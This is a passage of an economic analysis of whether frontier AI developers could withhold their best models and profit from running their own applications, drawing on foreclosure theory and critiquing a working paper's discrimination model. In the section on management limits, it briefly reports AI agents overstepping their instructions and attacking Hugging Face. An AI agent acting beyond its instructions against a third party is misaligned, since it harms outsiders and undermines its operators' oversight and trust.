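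Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that must pay for its planes whether or not it fills the seats. Anthropic usually contracts for computers 12 to 18 months ahead. In the second quarter it took in $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. In the third, computing costs rose 77% and revenue only 47%, which implies about $1.70 in revenue per dollar. An operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million, mainly because Anthropic rented $5 billion of extra capacity at short notice and recorded a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

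These commitments could reverse the argument from scarcity. While computers are scarce, a developer gives up little by keeping some for itself. Once the machines it has ordered arrive, it must fill them with paid work. Its own applications could provide that work if enough people bought them, but research brings in no cash until later.

Withholding the best model may also make it harder to buy the next round of computers. Dylan Patel argues that Anthropic and OpenAI outbid others for capacity because they earn more from it. If they sell only older models, rivals catch up with what is on the market, revenue per megawatt stalls and the two companies lose that advantage. Anthropic's third quarter may be an early example, since customers seem to notice quickly when a rival sells a better model. Growth slowed from 144% to 47% a quarter, which Mowshowitz partly blamed on several Opus models that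 users disliked, Fable 5's data retention and impressive competition from Astra.

Investors would also notice if Anthropic stopped selling its best model. Before the flotation, Tully asked whether any reasonable growth could justify a valuation near $2 trillion, and Big Technology expected withholding to "demolish" API revenue. But shareholders can't force Anthropic to sell a model. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must weigh shareholders' interests against its stated public purpose. The founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the board. The company had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments even before it sold shares, so it could afford to keep a model off the market for quite some time.

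OpenAI was less able to stop selling its best model in 2025, the last year for which full accounts have leaked. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also rejected keeping the best models back. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said in July, adding that concentrated power over AI was "a terrifying thing". OpenAI's public release of Astra in September is consistent with this, apart from the cybersecurity capabilities it held back. Altman's statement isn't binding, so he could still change his mind.

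### Telling a safety motive from a commercial one

If Thompson is right that Anthropic's leaders believe their own safety case, asking them about their motives will reveal little. Whether the company would have made the same choice with a harmless model is a more useful question, and some of its actions provide evidence.

One sign of whether a developer's motive is safety or commerce is how much it withholds. A developer worried about hacking can withhold the model's hacking abilities and sell the rest, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. If it also withholds harmless abilities, particularly ones its own products rely on, the motive is more likely commercial. The November pause is harder to interpret because it covers whole models. Anthropic may be unable to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones until its classifiers improve.

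Who gets access also helps show whether a developer is restricting a model for safety or for commercial reasons. A competitor with good security is no more likely than anyone else to misuse a model, so a developer that cares only about safety has no reason to exclude it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Microsoft, which trains its own models. OpenAI let security companies build GPT-5.5 into their products while it was selling its own, Codex Security. Both decisions helped possible competitors, so they make little sense as ways to protect the developer's own applications.

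A developer that says the model itself can't be trusted should also restrict its own staff's use of it. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research is a small step of this kind. If the developer fears only misuse by strangers, outsiders can't infer its motive from heavy internal use.

If Anthropic later trains on the Fable 5 traffic it keeps, Thompson will have been right about where the policy was heading. The company could make such training less likely by storing the data with a third party.

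The clearest sign of whether a developer is withholding a model for safety or for commercial reasons may come when another company sells or gives away an equally capable one. Withholding the model then protects almost nobody, so a developer that acted for safety should sell it. In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that eight other models could write the same attack code, and it would have trouble dismissing the same argument if others made it about a model Anthropic was keeping for itself. If Anthropic published how good its classifiers must be before the current pause ends, outsiders could check whether it resumed sales once the classifiers met that standard.

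## What developers can run themselves, and where that stops

Whether a developer can afford to stop selling its best model depends on what products and services it could run itself. Anthropic and OpenAI already operate coding tools, office software and a consulting business, and they publish results from models that outsiders can't use. But most of their products run on models that other firms can also rent, so they are good evidence of vertical integration but weak evidence of what happens when a developer withholds a model.

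### Software products

Anthropic launched its coding application, Claude Code, in February 2025. Many programmers already used GitHub Copilot, which belongs to Microsoft, or Cursor, which ran largely on Anthropic's models. Anthropic was therefore competing with one of its best customers, as Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) points out. OpenAI sells a similar product, Codex.

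Claude Cowork is Anthropic's application for office work, which can connect to a company's email, documents and contracts. On 30 January 2026 Anthropic announced 11 plug-ins that adapt it to particular kinds of work. The legal plug-in reviews contracts, tracks compliance and sorts non-disclosure agreements, according to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. The plug-ins are open source, so competitors can copy them, but Anthropic still earns money from the application and its underlying model. In May Anthropic added ten templates for financial work, such as preparing client pitches and closing the month's accounts.

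Anthropic and OpenAI sold the models behind these products through their APIs rather than withholding them for safety or profit, although Anthropic cut off a few rivals (discussed in a later section).

### What happened to the other coding tools

JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers. JetBrains itself sells programming software, including an AI tool that about 9% of the respondents used.

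| Tool | Used at work, earlier survey | Used at work, May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% (January 2026) | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% (mid-2025) | 21% |
| Codex | 3% (January 2026) | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% (January 2026) | 12% |

The older tools lost share, but the companies selling them didn't necessarily lose revenue. *2026* (2026), a report on business spending by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimates that the coding market grew 7.7-fold in a year to $34 billion. Claude Code and Codex grew from about $1 billion to $24 billion, while the rest of the market grew 2.9-fold to about $10 billion. These figures imply that the rest of the market's share fell from about four-fifths to under a third.

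Menlo discloses that it is an investor in Anthropic, and it combined a survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers with its own analysis of the market (Rojas 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*). Gartner's *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum* put the market at $9.8–11.0 billion a year as of April. At Menlo's growth rate, that would have become about $24 billion by September, so the two firms probably also define the market differently. The venture capital firm a16z found that Copilot led among large enterprises, and that 65% of them said they preferred established suppliers' products when these were available. Claude Code's lead among individual programmers is therefore better established than its lead in corporate budgets.

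Anthropic gained this lead while selling its models to competitors. It had other advantages, such as cheap subscriptions for heavy users, but the coding market is still evidence that a developer can win a large business without withholding its models.

### The sell-off of February 2026

Investors expected something similar in law and finance. On 3 February, four days after Anthropic announced the Cowork plug-ins, shares fell in three companies that sell legal information and software: Thomson Reuters by 16%, RELX by 14% and Wolters Kluwer by 13%, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed*. LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, lost nearly 20%, and the financial-data company FactSet lost 10.5%. Goodman reports falls of 7–11% at software companies including DocuSign, Salesforce and Adobe, and a 1.6% fall in the Nasdaq-100.

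Anthropic's announcement was only one cause of the selloff. *Claude Cowork AI Agent Deepens Software Sector Selloff* reports that Thomson Reuters shares were down 33% for the year by then, which means they had already lost about a fifth of their value before that Tuesday. RELX's share price had almost halved since the previous February. Investors had been worried about AI for months before the plug-ins gave them a specific product to react to.

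The fall was also poor evidence of lost business, because hardly any law firm could have replaced its software in four days. Brookings called the reaction probably excessive, since most law firms and financial companies would still want an outside vendor to monitor and validate software they rely on for important work. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* described a greater threat to Thomson Reuters' tools for automating legal work than to its large legal database. Anthropic could copy the functions of such a tool fairly easily, but it would have much more trouble copying decades of edited legal material.

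Thomson Reuters made a similar defence in Fortune (2026), arguing that legal AI needs authoritative sources and expert oversight in addition to the model. The company has an interest in saying so. Its argument is strongest for questions where a lawyer must cite the right authority, and weaker for sorting routine non-disclosure agreements.

### Services and published results

Some customers want the developer to fit a model into their business for them. On 11 May 2026 OpenAI announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it controls, and agreed to buy the consulting firm Tomoro to staff it. VC Cafe's *From Renting Infrastructure to Selling Solutions* (2026) reports that Tomoro brought about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. They help a client choose which work to give the model, connect it to internal systems and redesign the process around it. OpenAI did not withhold any model to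 create this business. The number of staff limits how many clients it can take on. If each client needed five people at a time, 150 could serve 30 clients.

Developers also publish results from unreleased models, such as OpenAI's proof of a Millennium Prize problem and the flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source programs. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for safety. OpenAI's reason for not releasing its model is less clear, since a developer may publish a model's first results before it has finished testing the model.

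Proofs suit this arrangement because the recipient doesn't have to trust the model. A mathematician can check the argument, or a computer can check a formal version of it. The same is true of software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it can't fail in some specified way. But someone has to state precisely what the software should do, and if they get that wrong, even a correct proof is of little use to the customer.

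These examples don't show that a developer could earn enough from such work to support itself. Once a proof is public, everyone can use it for free, and the maintainers of open-source programs seldom have money to pay for security reports. Designs for new drugs are easier to sell, because a patent can keep others from using the molecule.

### AlphaFold 3 and Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic Labs designs drugs with AI. Demis Hassabis founded it in 2021 inside Alphabet, Google's parent company, and runs both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind. Isomorphic grew out of DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2, which companies may use freely.

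AlphaFold 3, launched in May 2024, also predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, including possible drugs. That made it much more valuable to drug companies, and DeepMind restricted it more tightly. Researchers could use it for non-commercial work through a free web server, which offered a short list of small molecules. The *Nature* paper came without the code. After scientists protested, DeepMind published the code in November 2024 and offered academics the trained parameters on request, only for non-commercial use.

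Isomorphic had helped develop the model and could use it for its own drug programmes. In the same year it signed research deals with the drug companies Novartis and Eli Lilly (Fortune, 2025). The restrictions make more sense as a way to protect this business than as a safety measure, because the non-commercial condition would exclude a drug company with excellent security but not an academic with bad intentions.

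Isomorphic went further with its next system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE). Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced in February that IsoDDE was more accurate than AlphaFold 3, and more than twice as accurate on one difficult benchmark. It can also estimate how tightly a molecule will bind to its target, which helps chemists decide which molecules to make. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reports that the company is keeping the model to itself, so scientists who develop open-source tools have to guess how it works.

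Profit is the most likely reason Isomorphic withholds IsoDDE, since its business depends on designing better molecules than other companies can. IsoDDE is the clearest case so far of a company withholding a model and selling what the model produces. But it is specialised, so its success or failure won't settle how well a developer could do this with a general model across many trades.

Investors think the business is promising. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November, which *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) describes as the year's two largest biotech financings. An earlier $600 million round brings the total to $7.7 billion. Patients have yet to benefit, since its drugs had still not entered human trials when Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results in November. The company first aimed to start trials by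 the end of 2025, then moved the goal to the end of 2026, according to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026).

### From a model to an approved medicine

Isomorphic Labs' deal with the drug company Merck shows how much of a medicine's development happens outside the model. Under the deal, which Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026) reported on 19 November, the two companies are looking for a small molecule that acts on a target involved in cancer.

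| Step | Who does it in the Merck deal | Could an AI developer own it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supply data about the target | Merck | Partly, with its own laboratories or by buying data |
| Design molecules | Isomorphic | Yes |
| Test them in the laboratory and in animals | Merck | Yes, or it could hire contract laboratories |
| Run trials in people | Merck | Yes, with a lot of money, but it would still need hospitals and volunteers |
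| Win approval | Merck applies and regulators decide | It could own the application, but never the decision |
| Manufacture and sell the medicine | Merck | Yes, though an established company may do it more cheaply |

Isomorphic gets an upfront payment, further payments if the project reaches agreed milestones, and royalties on sales. Dubach (2026) put the upfront cash in its earlier deals at $82.5 million, about 2% of their headline value. Most of the money therefore depends on steps that Isomorphic doesn't control. It can also pay part of the Merck project's development costs in return for higher royalties, without having to run the trials.

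A better model can't shorten these steps much. Suppose, in round figures, that a company needs three years to design a drug, one year to test it in animals and seven years for human trials and approval. If AI made the design instantaneous, the whole process would still take eight years, down from eleven. Trials are slow largely because doctors have to wait to see what happens to patients.

Better designs could help more by failing less often. Historically, about one in ten drugs that enter human trials has won approval. If better molecules raised that to two in ten, a company would need to test five drugs for each success instead of ten, and would save far more than the cost of design. In that case, Isomorphic has a reason to own some trials, because it would keep the savings. It says it is building its own capacity for clinical development. The payoff is still uncertain. Dubach notes that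 as of February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any drug discovered by AI.

### Coase and the size of the firm

A developer could in principle buy a drug company, a law practice and a chain of hospitals, but firms usually stop well short of this. The economist Ronald Coase explained why in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). He argued that firms exist because using the market has its own costs. A buyer has to find a supplier, negotiate a price and agree on a contract, whereas a manager can tell an employee what to do. But managers make more mistakes as they take on more activities, so a firm grows until organising one more activity inside it costs as much as buying the same thing from somebody else.

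OpenAI seems to have judged that advising large clients was worth doing in-house, and it bought a firm that already knew how. Isomorphic judged, at least in the Merck deal, that it wasn't worth making and selling cancer drugs itself. Both companies could compare doing the work themselves with leaving it to others.

When a developer withholds a model, outside firms can't build applications on it. Suppose an outside firm could run a hospital-billing application for $10 million a year, but the developer would need $15 million because it doesn't know the trade. If hospitals would pay $16 million, the developer can still run the application, at an extra cost of $5 million. If they would pay only $12 million, nobody builds it on the withheld model, though an outside firm with access could have made a profit. The loss from keeping applications in-house therefore includes useful products that are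 never built, and it is greatest in small trades that no developer thinks worth learning.

The developer could reduce this loss by buying specialist firms, as OpenAI did with Tomoro. The acquired staff know the work, but someone at the parent company still has to choose which firms to buy and notice when one is badly run. A separate company like Isomorphic eases the problem because it has its own president, staff and outside investors. But it shares a chief executive with Google DeepMind, so some of the strain on top management remains.

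### Hayek and knowledge outside the model

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much useful economic knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. This knowledge is scattered among many people, changes quickly and is often hard to convey in reports to a central authority. Hayek was arguing against planning a whole economy. A developer choosing its products has a much smaller task, but it faces a version of the same problem when it tries to serve dozens of trades from one headquarters.

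An accountant who closes a company's books each month may know that one supplier always bills late and that the warehouse counts returned goods twice. Anthropic's template for the monthly close can't include these facts. The customer can give the model access to invoices and emails, which will reveal some of them, but the rest aren't written down.

Customers also discover uses that a developer wouldn't have thought of. Programmers were already paying for AI coding tools such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor when Anthropic launched Claude Code. A developer that had never let outsiders build on its models might have learned of this demand later, or built a worse product. API access lets thousands of firms try ideas at their own expense, and the developer can see which ones succeed. If it withholds its best model, it has to come up with the ideas and pay for the failures itself.

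Spending patterns fit this account reasonably well. According to Menlo Ventures, coding tools and chatbots make up 76% of the $77.3 billion that businesses spend on AI applications. Menlo thinks AI agents do best where they can act on their own, learn the workflow and verify the result. Established suppliers have 91% of the market for AI in IT departments and 68% in human resources, where they already hold many of the customer's records. Their lead could also reflect companies' habit of buying from suppliers they know.

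### Which limits stronger AI would loosen

Management attention is probably the easiest limit to loosen. If agents could supervise other agents, learn a client's systems and report only the hard decisions, OpenAI would need far fewer than five people per client. How many fewer depends on how far the developer can trust its agents. If they overstep their instructions, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face, managers have to use some of the time saved to watch them.

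Coase recognised that an invention can reduce the cost of both running firms and using markets. AI can help a large company manage more activities, but it can also help a small one find suppliers and write contracts, so its effect on the size of firms depends on which of these costs falls more. Withholding a model gives the developer an advantage, because it can manage its own business with its best model while small firms have to use older ones.

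Stronger AI would only partly solve the problem of local knowledge. A model could interview staff, watch how they work and remember all of it, which no consultant can do. But it can learn only what people are willing to tell it, and employees who expect it to replace them have good reason to keep quiet.

Private data is harder still, because a more capable model can't deduce facts that only the customer has recorded. This is why Merck's data is valuable to Isomorphic. A developer can offer to pay for access, but the customer can refuse to sell. The developer can also collect new data in its own laboratories, but experiments take time.

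A developer mostly needs money and time to acquire physical assets and put them to use. With tens of billions of dollars, it can buy laboratories or factories. AI may help it use them better, but it can't make cells grow or patients recover as fast as computers process information.

Licensing rules can keep a developer out of a business however good its model is. In most American states only lawyers may own a law firm, so a developer could sell contract review there but couldn't own a practice that represents clients in court. Legislators could change such rules if AI proved more reliable than people, though the professions would resist. Liability may even become a stronger limit as models improve, because a more capable model will do work where mistakes do more harm.

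Customers would probably also fear their supplier more. Asoni, Farronato and colleagues surveyed business leaders for *Contested Ground* (2025) and found that companies were using several AI providers at once, probably because they were wary of lock-in. Some of these economists had advised technology firms, including Microsoft, on competition cases. A bank or drug company has more reason to be wary once its supplier can enter its trade. Merck, for example, is giving data for a cancer project to a company that is developing its own cancer drugs. Merck presumably has contractual protection, and it could have gone to other firms that design drugs with AI. A customer that needed a model nobody else could match would have to accept the risk or do without the model.

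## When a developer gains by disadvantaging its own customers

A bank or drug company that buys from a possible competitor has to guess what the supplier would gain by treating it badly. Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier weakens or excludes rivals by withholding or degrading an input they need. A developer that sells API access and also runs its own applications can do this, but it doesn't necessarily gain when its rivals suffer, because they are also its customers.

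Economists have long disagreed about how often foreclosure is profitable. *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) describes one sceptical argument. If a supplier with 10% of its market merges with a buyer that has 10% of its own market, other companies still hold 90% of each, so the merger seems to create no new power. This argument is harder to apply to a supplier whose product nobody else can sell.

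### Why excluding customers may gain nothing

Suppose one developer has the only model that can do a certain job, and outside firms can build applications on it at no further cost. Each job costs the developer $20 in computing. Nobody would pay $140 for the job, and every dollar off that price brings in one more customer. A developer that owned the only application would charge $80, sell 60 jobs and make a profit of $3,600.

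The developer can make the same $3,600 without owning an application. If many outside firms compete, they add no markup to the price of the model, so the developer can charge them $80 a job and customers still pay $80. Driving these firms out would gain the developer nothing, because there is one final market and therefore only one monopoly profit to take. Rey and Tirole (2006), in *A Primer on Foreclosure*, trace this argument to the Chicago School, notably Robert Bork and Richard Posner. Outside firms may even increase the developer's profit by offering more variety or working more cheaply than its own staff.

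The argument holds only if the developer can collect the whole profit through its API price. Riordan (2005), in *Competitive Effects of Vertical Integration*, points out that this requires buyers to use the input in fixed proportion to what they sell. That is doubtful for AI, because an outside firm can respond to a higher API price by sending its easy requests to a cheaper model. The developer then loses some of the profit, which gives it a reason to own the application.

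### How integration can lower prices

Now suppose only one outside firm builds on the model, and it has market power of its own. The developer still does best by charging $80 a job. The outside firm adds its own markup and charges customers $110, so only 30 buy. The developer makes $1,800 and the outside firm $900. A single company owning both would charge $80 and make $3,600, so its owners and customers would be better off. Removing this double markup is the classic argument for vertical integration.

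The two companies could get the same result with a better contract. The developer could charge its cost of $20 a job and take its profit as a fixed fee. But as Riordan notes, bargaining tends to leave a markup in the price when the supplier doesn't know how much the buyer earns. A developer with thousands of API customers in different trades will rarely know this.

A developer that runs its own applications can remove a second markup only if outside firms were charging one. If Dylan Patel is right that these firms have captured very little of the value so far, customers have little to gain from removing their markup.

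Evidence from other industries is mixed. In Riordan's survey, cable television operators that owned channels sold more subscriptions, as the double-markup theory predicts, but were also less likely to carry some rival channels. Concrete prices tended to fall as cement and concrete production became more integrated in local markets. Petrol refiners that owned filling stations charged higher wholesale prices in cities where they competed more with independent stations.

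### When exclusion pays

Later economists found gaps in the Chicago argument. One is that a monopolist may be unable to keep its promises. If the developer with the $20 job has two outside firms as customers, it would like to sell each of them 30 jobs for $2,400, so that the final price stays at $80. But once the first firm has signed, the developer and the second firm can make more together by secretly agreeing on 45 jobs instead of 30. The price then falls to $65, and the first firm's 30 jobs bring in only $1,950. A sensible firm foresees this and refuses to pay $2,400. In Rey and Tirole's solution, which they credit to Hart and Tirole, each firm buys 40 jobs, the price is $60 and the developer makes $3,200.

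The developer can recover the missing $400 by buying one of the firms and refusing to supply the other. It then has no reason to make a secret deal, because the deal would hurt its own application. The price customers pay rises from $60 back to $80.

| Arrangement | Price to customers | Jobs sold | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many competing outside firms | $80 | 60 | $3,600 |
| One outside firm with market power | $110 | 30 | $2,700 |
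| Two outside firms with secret contracts | $60 | 80 | $3,200 |
| The developer's own application only | $80 | 60 | $3,600 |

Whether in-house operation raises or lowers the price therefore depends on what it replaces. The developer gains most from excluding its customers when many of them sell much the same thing, because they would otherwise compete away the profit. When their products differ, excluding them also loses sales that the developer's own application can't replace.

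Laboratory experiments partly support the theory. In a study by Martin, Norman and Snyder, which both surveys discuss, people played a supplier and two buyers. Secret offers often led to more output and lower profit, and integration returned both to near the monopoly level. But buyers often rejected offers that left them almost nothing, so the supplier could not take all the profit, as the theory assumes it can.

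A different argument applies when several companies can supply the input. In a 1990 model by Ordover, Saloner and Salop, as Riordan explains it, a supplier merges with one buyer and stops selling to the rest. The remaining suppliers face less competition and raise their prices, so the other buyers' costs go up and the merged company's application gains customers. But once the other suppliers have raised their prices, the merged company could easily profit by undercutting them. It therefore needs some way to commit to not selling, such as a reputation for never selling or a product that doesn't work with other companies' systems.

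A safety policy could serve the same purpose. A developer that has told the public a model is too dangerous to sell would be embarrassed to start selling it because API prices had risen. Other developers therefore have more reason to believe it won't sell, and they can raise their own prices. This effect occurs even if the developer adopted the policy only for safety.

Close rivals also limit how far a developer will want to disadvantage its customers. Rey and Tirole find that an integrated supplier will usually sell something to its competitors if they could otherwise buy an inferior substitute, since it would rather make the sale than lose it to another supplier. A supplier can also lose sales merely because it is able to exclude customers. AT&T separated from its equipment business in 1995. Regional telephone companies were large buyers of that equipment and were about to compete with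 AT&T for calls, so they had reason to buy elsewhere in case AT&T favoured its own network.

A supplier can also keep selling to its rivals, but on worse terms. Large American airlines once owned the computer systems that travel agents used to book flights. Smaller airlines could appear in these systems, but before regulators intervened in 1984, they were thought to pay high fees for poor positions on the screen. Position mattered because most agents didn't scroll far.

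### A model of better and worse service

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, working paper, April 2026) applies this idea to AI. It models one developer that sells API access and also runs its own application. Several identical outside firms each run one application on the developer's model. Each customer chooses one of these applications or none.

In the first stage, the developer sets the fee for access and decides how good a service to give itself and each rival. Service includes speed, reliability, the amount of text the model accepts and access to features. Outside firms then see the terms and decide whether to enter. In the second stage, every firm in the market decides how much effort to put into its application and what to charge, and then customers choose.

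The quality that customers experience is

Q = αq + (1 − α)e

where q is the service an application gets from the model, e is the firm's own effort, and α is the share of quality that comes from the model. Besanson puts α at roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for coding and 0.4 to 0.5 for creative writing, but these are judgements.

The developer earns a margin on its own application and a flat fee from each rival, and it pays for the computers. That cost rises with the square of the service it provides. The most profitable difference between the service it gives itself and the service it gives a rival is

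gap = (1/γ) × { αm·s_U·[(1 − s_U) + s] − pρη/q }

Here m is the developer's margin on its own application, s_U is that application's market share, and s is each rival's share. The fee is p, and ρ is the probability that a rival enters, while η measures how strongly entry responds to service. In this formula, q is the rival's service and γ is the cost of providing service.

The formula combines these effects:

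- **αm·s_U(1 − s_U)** is what the developer gains by improving its own application, which draws customers from everyone else.
- **αm·s_U·s** is what it gains by making one rival's application worse. The more customers the rival has, the more there are to take.
- **pρη/q** is the fee income it loses because worse service drives rivals away.
- **1/γ** shrinks the gap when good service is expensive to provide.

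Worse service from the developer also hurts rivals indirectly. A firm with fewer customers earns less from improving its application, so it puts in less effort. Its customers are then harmed by both the worse service and the reduced effort.

### Working through the numbers

In one example, a developer has half the market and each rival has 10%. The cost parameter is 1, the AI model's share of quality is 0.8, and the margin is 2, as the economic model implies for a company with half the market. The developer gives itself a service level of 0.8 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.40.

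The rivals' service q appears on both sides of its own equation, which rearranges to q² + 0.08q = R, where R is the API revenue term pρη. The 0.08 is the gain from taking a rival's customers, 0.8 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.1.

| | R = 0.05 | R = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Service the developer gives itself | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Service it gives each rival | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Service a supplier with no application would give each firm | 0.22 | 0.50 |

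When API revenue matters little, the developer gives rivals less than half the service it gives itself. The gap disappears when API revenue matters a lot, with the changeover at R = 0.192. In the right-hand column, the formula gives rivals better service than the developer's own application. Besanson considers that implausible because all the applications share the same computers, so that column is best read as equal treatment.

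The last row sets the developer's margin to zero, to show what a supplier with no application to protect would do. In the left-hand column, that supplier would give rivals 0.22, and the integrated developer gives them 0.19, about 16% less. Only this reduction comes from protecting the developer's own application. Most of the gap in that column arises because the developer keeps all the profit from improving its own application but only a flat fee from a rival's. An outsider who found such a gap could not conclude that the developer was trying to hurt its rivals. Equal service doesn't rule that out either, since rivals in the right-hand column still get less than a neutral supplier would give them.

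The right-hand column is also harder to reach than it looks. A rival with 10% of the market earns at most about 0.11 before paying the fee, so the fee can't exceed that. Even if every rival entered, R could reach 0.192 only if a 1% cut in service drove away more than 1.7% of rivals. Besanson considers losses between 0.2% and 0.8%. With these market shares, the developer treats rivals equally only if they can leave very easily.

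The formula follows from the two conditions Besanson derives, one for each kind of service, but the derivation is incomplete. It counts the fee the developer loses when a rival leaves but not the customers the developer gains, so it understates the motive to discriminate. The developer is also supposed to choose the fee, but the proof never solves for it. The claim that a higher fee reduces discrimination therefore holds only if it doesn't drive away so many rivals that fee income falls.

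Holding market shares fixed leaves out another effect. If rivals' service dropped from 0.40 to 0.19, their sales would fall by about 16% relative to the developer's, even before anyone changed prices or effort. The developer's larger share would then change the best level of service again.

The developer's incentives can also change over time. In a two-period version, the developer treats everyone equally while outside firms are deciding whether to build on its model. Once they have spent money doing so, it worsens their service until they only barely prefer staying to switching. Before Anthropic released Opus 4.7, customers complained of a similar decline in Opus 4.6. Some suspected that the company had moved computers to Mythos, which Anthropic denied. Besanson treats the episode as a hypothesis to test, because a shortage of computers or a change in customers' requests could look much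 the same from outside.

### What the published estimates can support

Besanson also estimates gaps of 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. Anthropic's low figure makes sense, because the company would be risking its business and API sales, which the paper puts at about 80% of its revenue, to win a few more chatbot users. Coding is a greater worry, because Claude Code competes with tools that run on the same API. Besanson gives no estimate for coding and found no public evidence in April that Anthropic favoured its own tool.

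The estimates can't have been calculated correctly from the formula. With Google's published inputs, a margin of 0.40 and a model share of 0.80, the service Google gives itself can't exceed 0.08 whatever its market share. The gap can't be larger than that, so 0.27 is impossible. One reason may be that 0.40 looks like an accounting margin, whereas the margin in the model is always at least 1. The company rankings also rely heavily on a score for how many products each company owns, which isn't in the formula. They are better read as informed opinion about which companies have the most reason to favour themselves.

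The welfare figures are weaker still. The estimated annual loss from discrimination is $35–95 billion, with a central figure of $66 billion. Most of that range comes from the assumed loss per user, which runs from $8 to $25. At the central figure of $12 per user, Google's 5 billion users would lose $60 billion, but the paper lists $45 billion. Besanson calls these figures illustrative, and they are not a sound basis for deciding whether a rule is worth its cost.

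The theory depends more on the assumption of a single supplier. Besanson argues that many businesses depend on one model in practice because they have built their software around it, but accepts that tools for switching between models weaken the motive to discriminate. Meyers and Bourreau (2025) go further in *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?*. They think favouring one's own products is usually harmless where customers have good alternatives, and that harm to some independent firms needn't mean harm to competition. Amazon and Microsoft were among their project's supporters, though Meyers and Bourreau say the views are their own. They do list one relevant danger, that an integrated company might give its most advanced models only to preferred firms. An outside firm would then have few good alternatives, so their general reassurance wouldn't help it much.

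### Why a withheld model differs from a slower one

Under the formula, a developer serves its rivals badly but never refuses to serve them, as long as the API revenue term is positive. Besanson therefore treats restricted models separately, prompted by Anthropic's release of Opus 4.7 to everyone while only selected partners could use Mythos Preview.

The tier gap is the difference in capability between the best model and the one on general sale, as a share of the best model's capability. If the best model scores 100 on a test and the public one 70, the tier gap is 0.30. Partner exclusivity is the fraction of paying customers who can't use the best model. According to Proposition 5, the developer's gain from foreclosure rises with either measure as long as the other is above zero.

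For cybersecurity, Besanson puts the tier gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 at 0.25–0.40 and exclusivity at 0.95. By the paper's definition, exclusivity should be almost exactly 1, since Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers and gave only a few dozen organisations access to Mythos Preview. If a developer keeps a model in-house, exclusivity is exactly 1, even if anyone can buy the developer's application.

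A security company can make up for a slow model by starting its scans earlier, but an earlier start doesn't help if the better model is withheld and the one it has doesn't find the flaw. Poor service usually disadvantages customers to varying degrees, while withholding splits them into those who have the capability and those who don't.

To detect poor service, an auditor can send identical requests through the developer's application and its API and compare the answers, though the comparison is always imperfect because the application may have its own instructions and tools. If the developer withholds the model, the auditor has no API to compare with the application. The refusal may be public, but how much it costs outside firms is hard to measure without access to the model.

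The proof of Proposition 5 has a serious omission. It includes the customers that the developer's application wins but not the revenue the developer gives up by not selling its best model. That revenue also grows with the tier gap, because outside firms will pay more for a model that is further ahead. A bigger lead can therefore make selling more attractive, as it did in the earlier comparison between a long lead and a narrow one. Besanson also says the gain lasts as long as the developer keeps the model back, but this is true by assumption when there is only one supplier. If PitchBook is right that a benchmark lead halves every six to twelve months, much of the gain would disappear within a year or two.

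Proposition 5 concerns only the developer's private gain, and withholding a dangerous model can be good for the public even when it is also good for business. Suppose a restriction costs customers and outside firms $2 billion a year, and unrestricted access would cause $50 billion of expected damage (both figures are invented). The restriction is worth having if it prevents a tenth of that damage, but not if it prevents only a hundredth, perhaps because a similar model is already on sale. The developer's profit is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from profit alone which one applies. A later section discusses the conditions Besanson proposes for telling them apart.

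### When tying an application to one model is worth it

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what customers might gain from integration. It considers one application firm over two periods. In the first, the firm adapts a developer's AI model for its users and pays a fee for each use. In the second, a rival developer offers another AI model, and the firm can switch.

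Experience makes the application firm better at adapting the first developer's AI model, which gives it a reason to stay with that developer. But the tools and information that the first developer has published also make the rival's model easier to adapt. If the first developer and the application firm merge, the fee between them disappears, so the firm invests more in adaptation and gains experience faster. However, in the main version of the economic model, the merged company must use its own AI model in both periods, even if the rival's would be cheaper to adapt.

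The outcome depends on how much the firm learns from experience, which Xu and colleagues represent with a number k. In their numerical example, the application earns 5 for each unit of use. The first developer charges a fee of 2.5 when k is low, and the rival charges 0.5. If k is 0.15, the formulas give these results:

| | Separate companies | Merged company |
|---|---|---|
| Use in the first period | 3.1 | 6.3 |
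| Use in the second period | 14.1 | 12.1 |
| Joint profit of developer and application firm | 43.4 | 45.9 |
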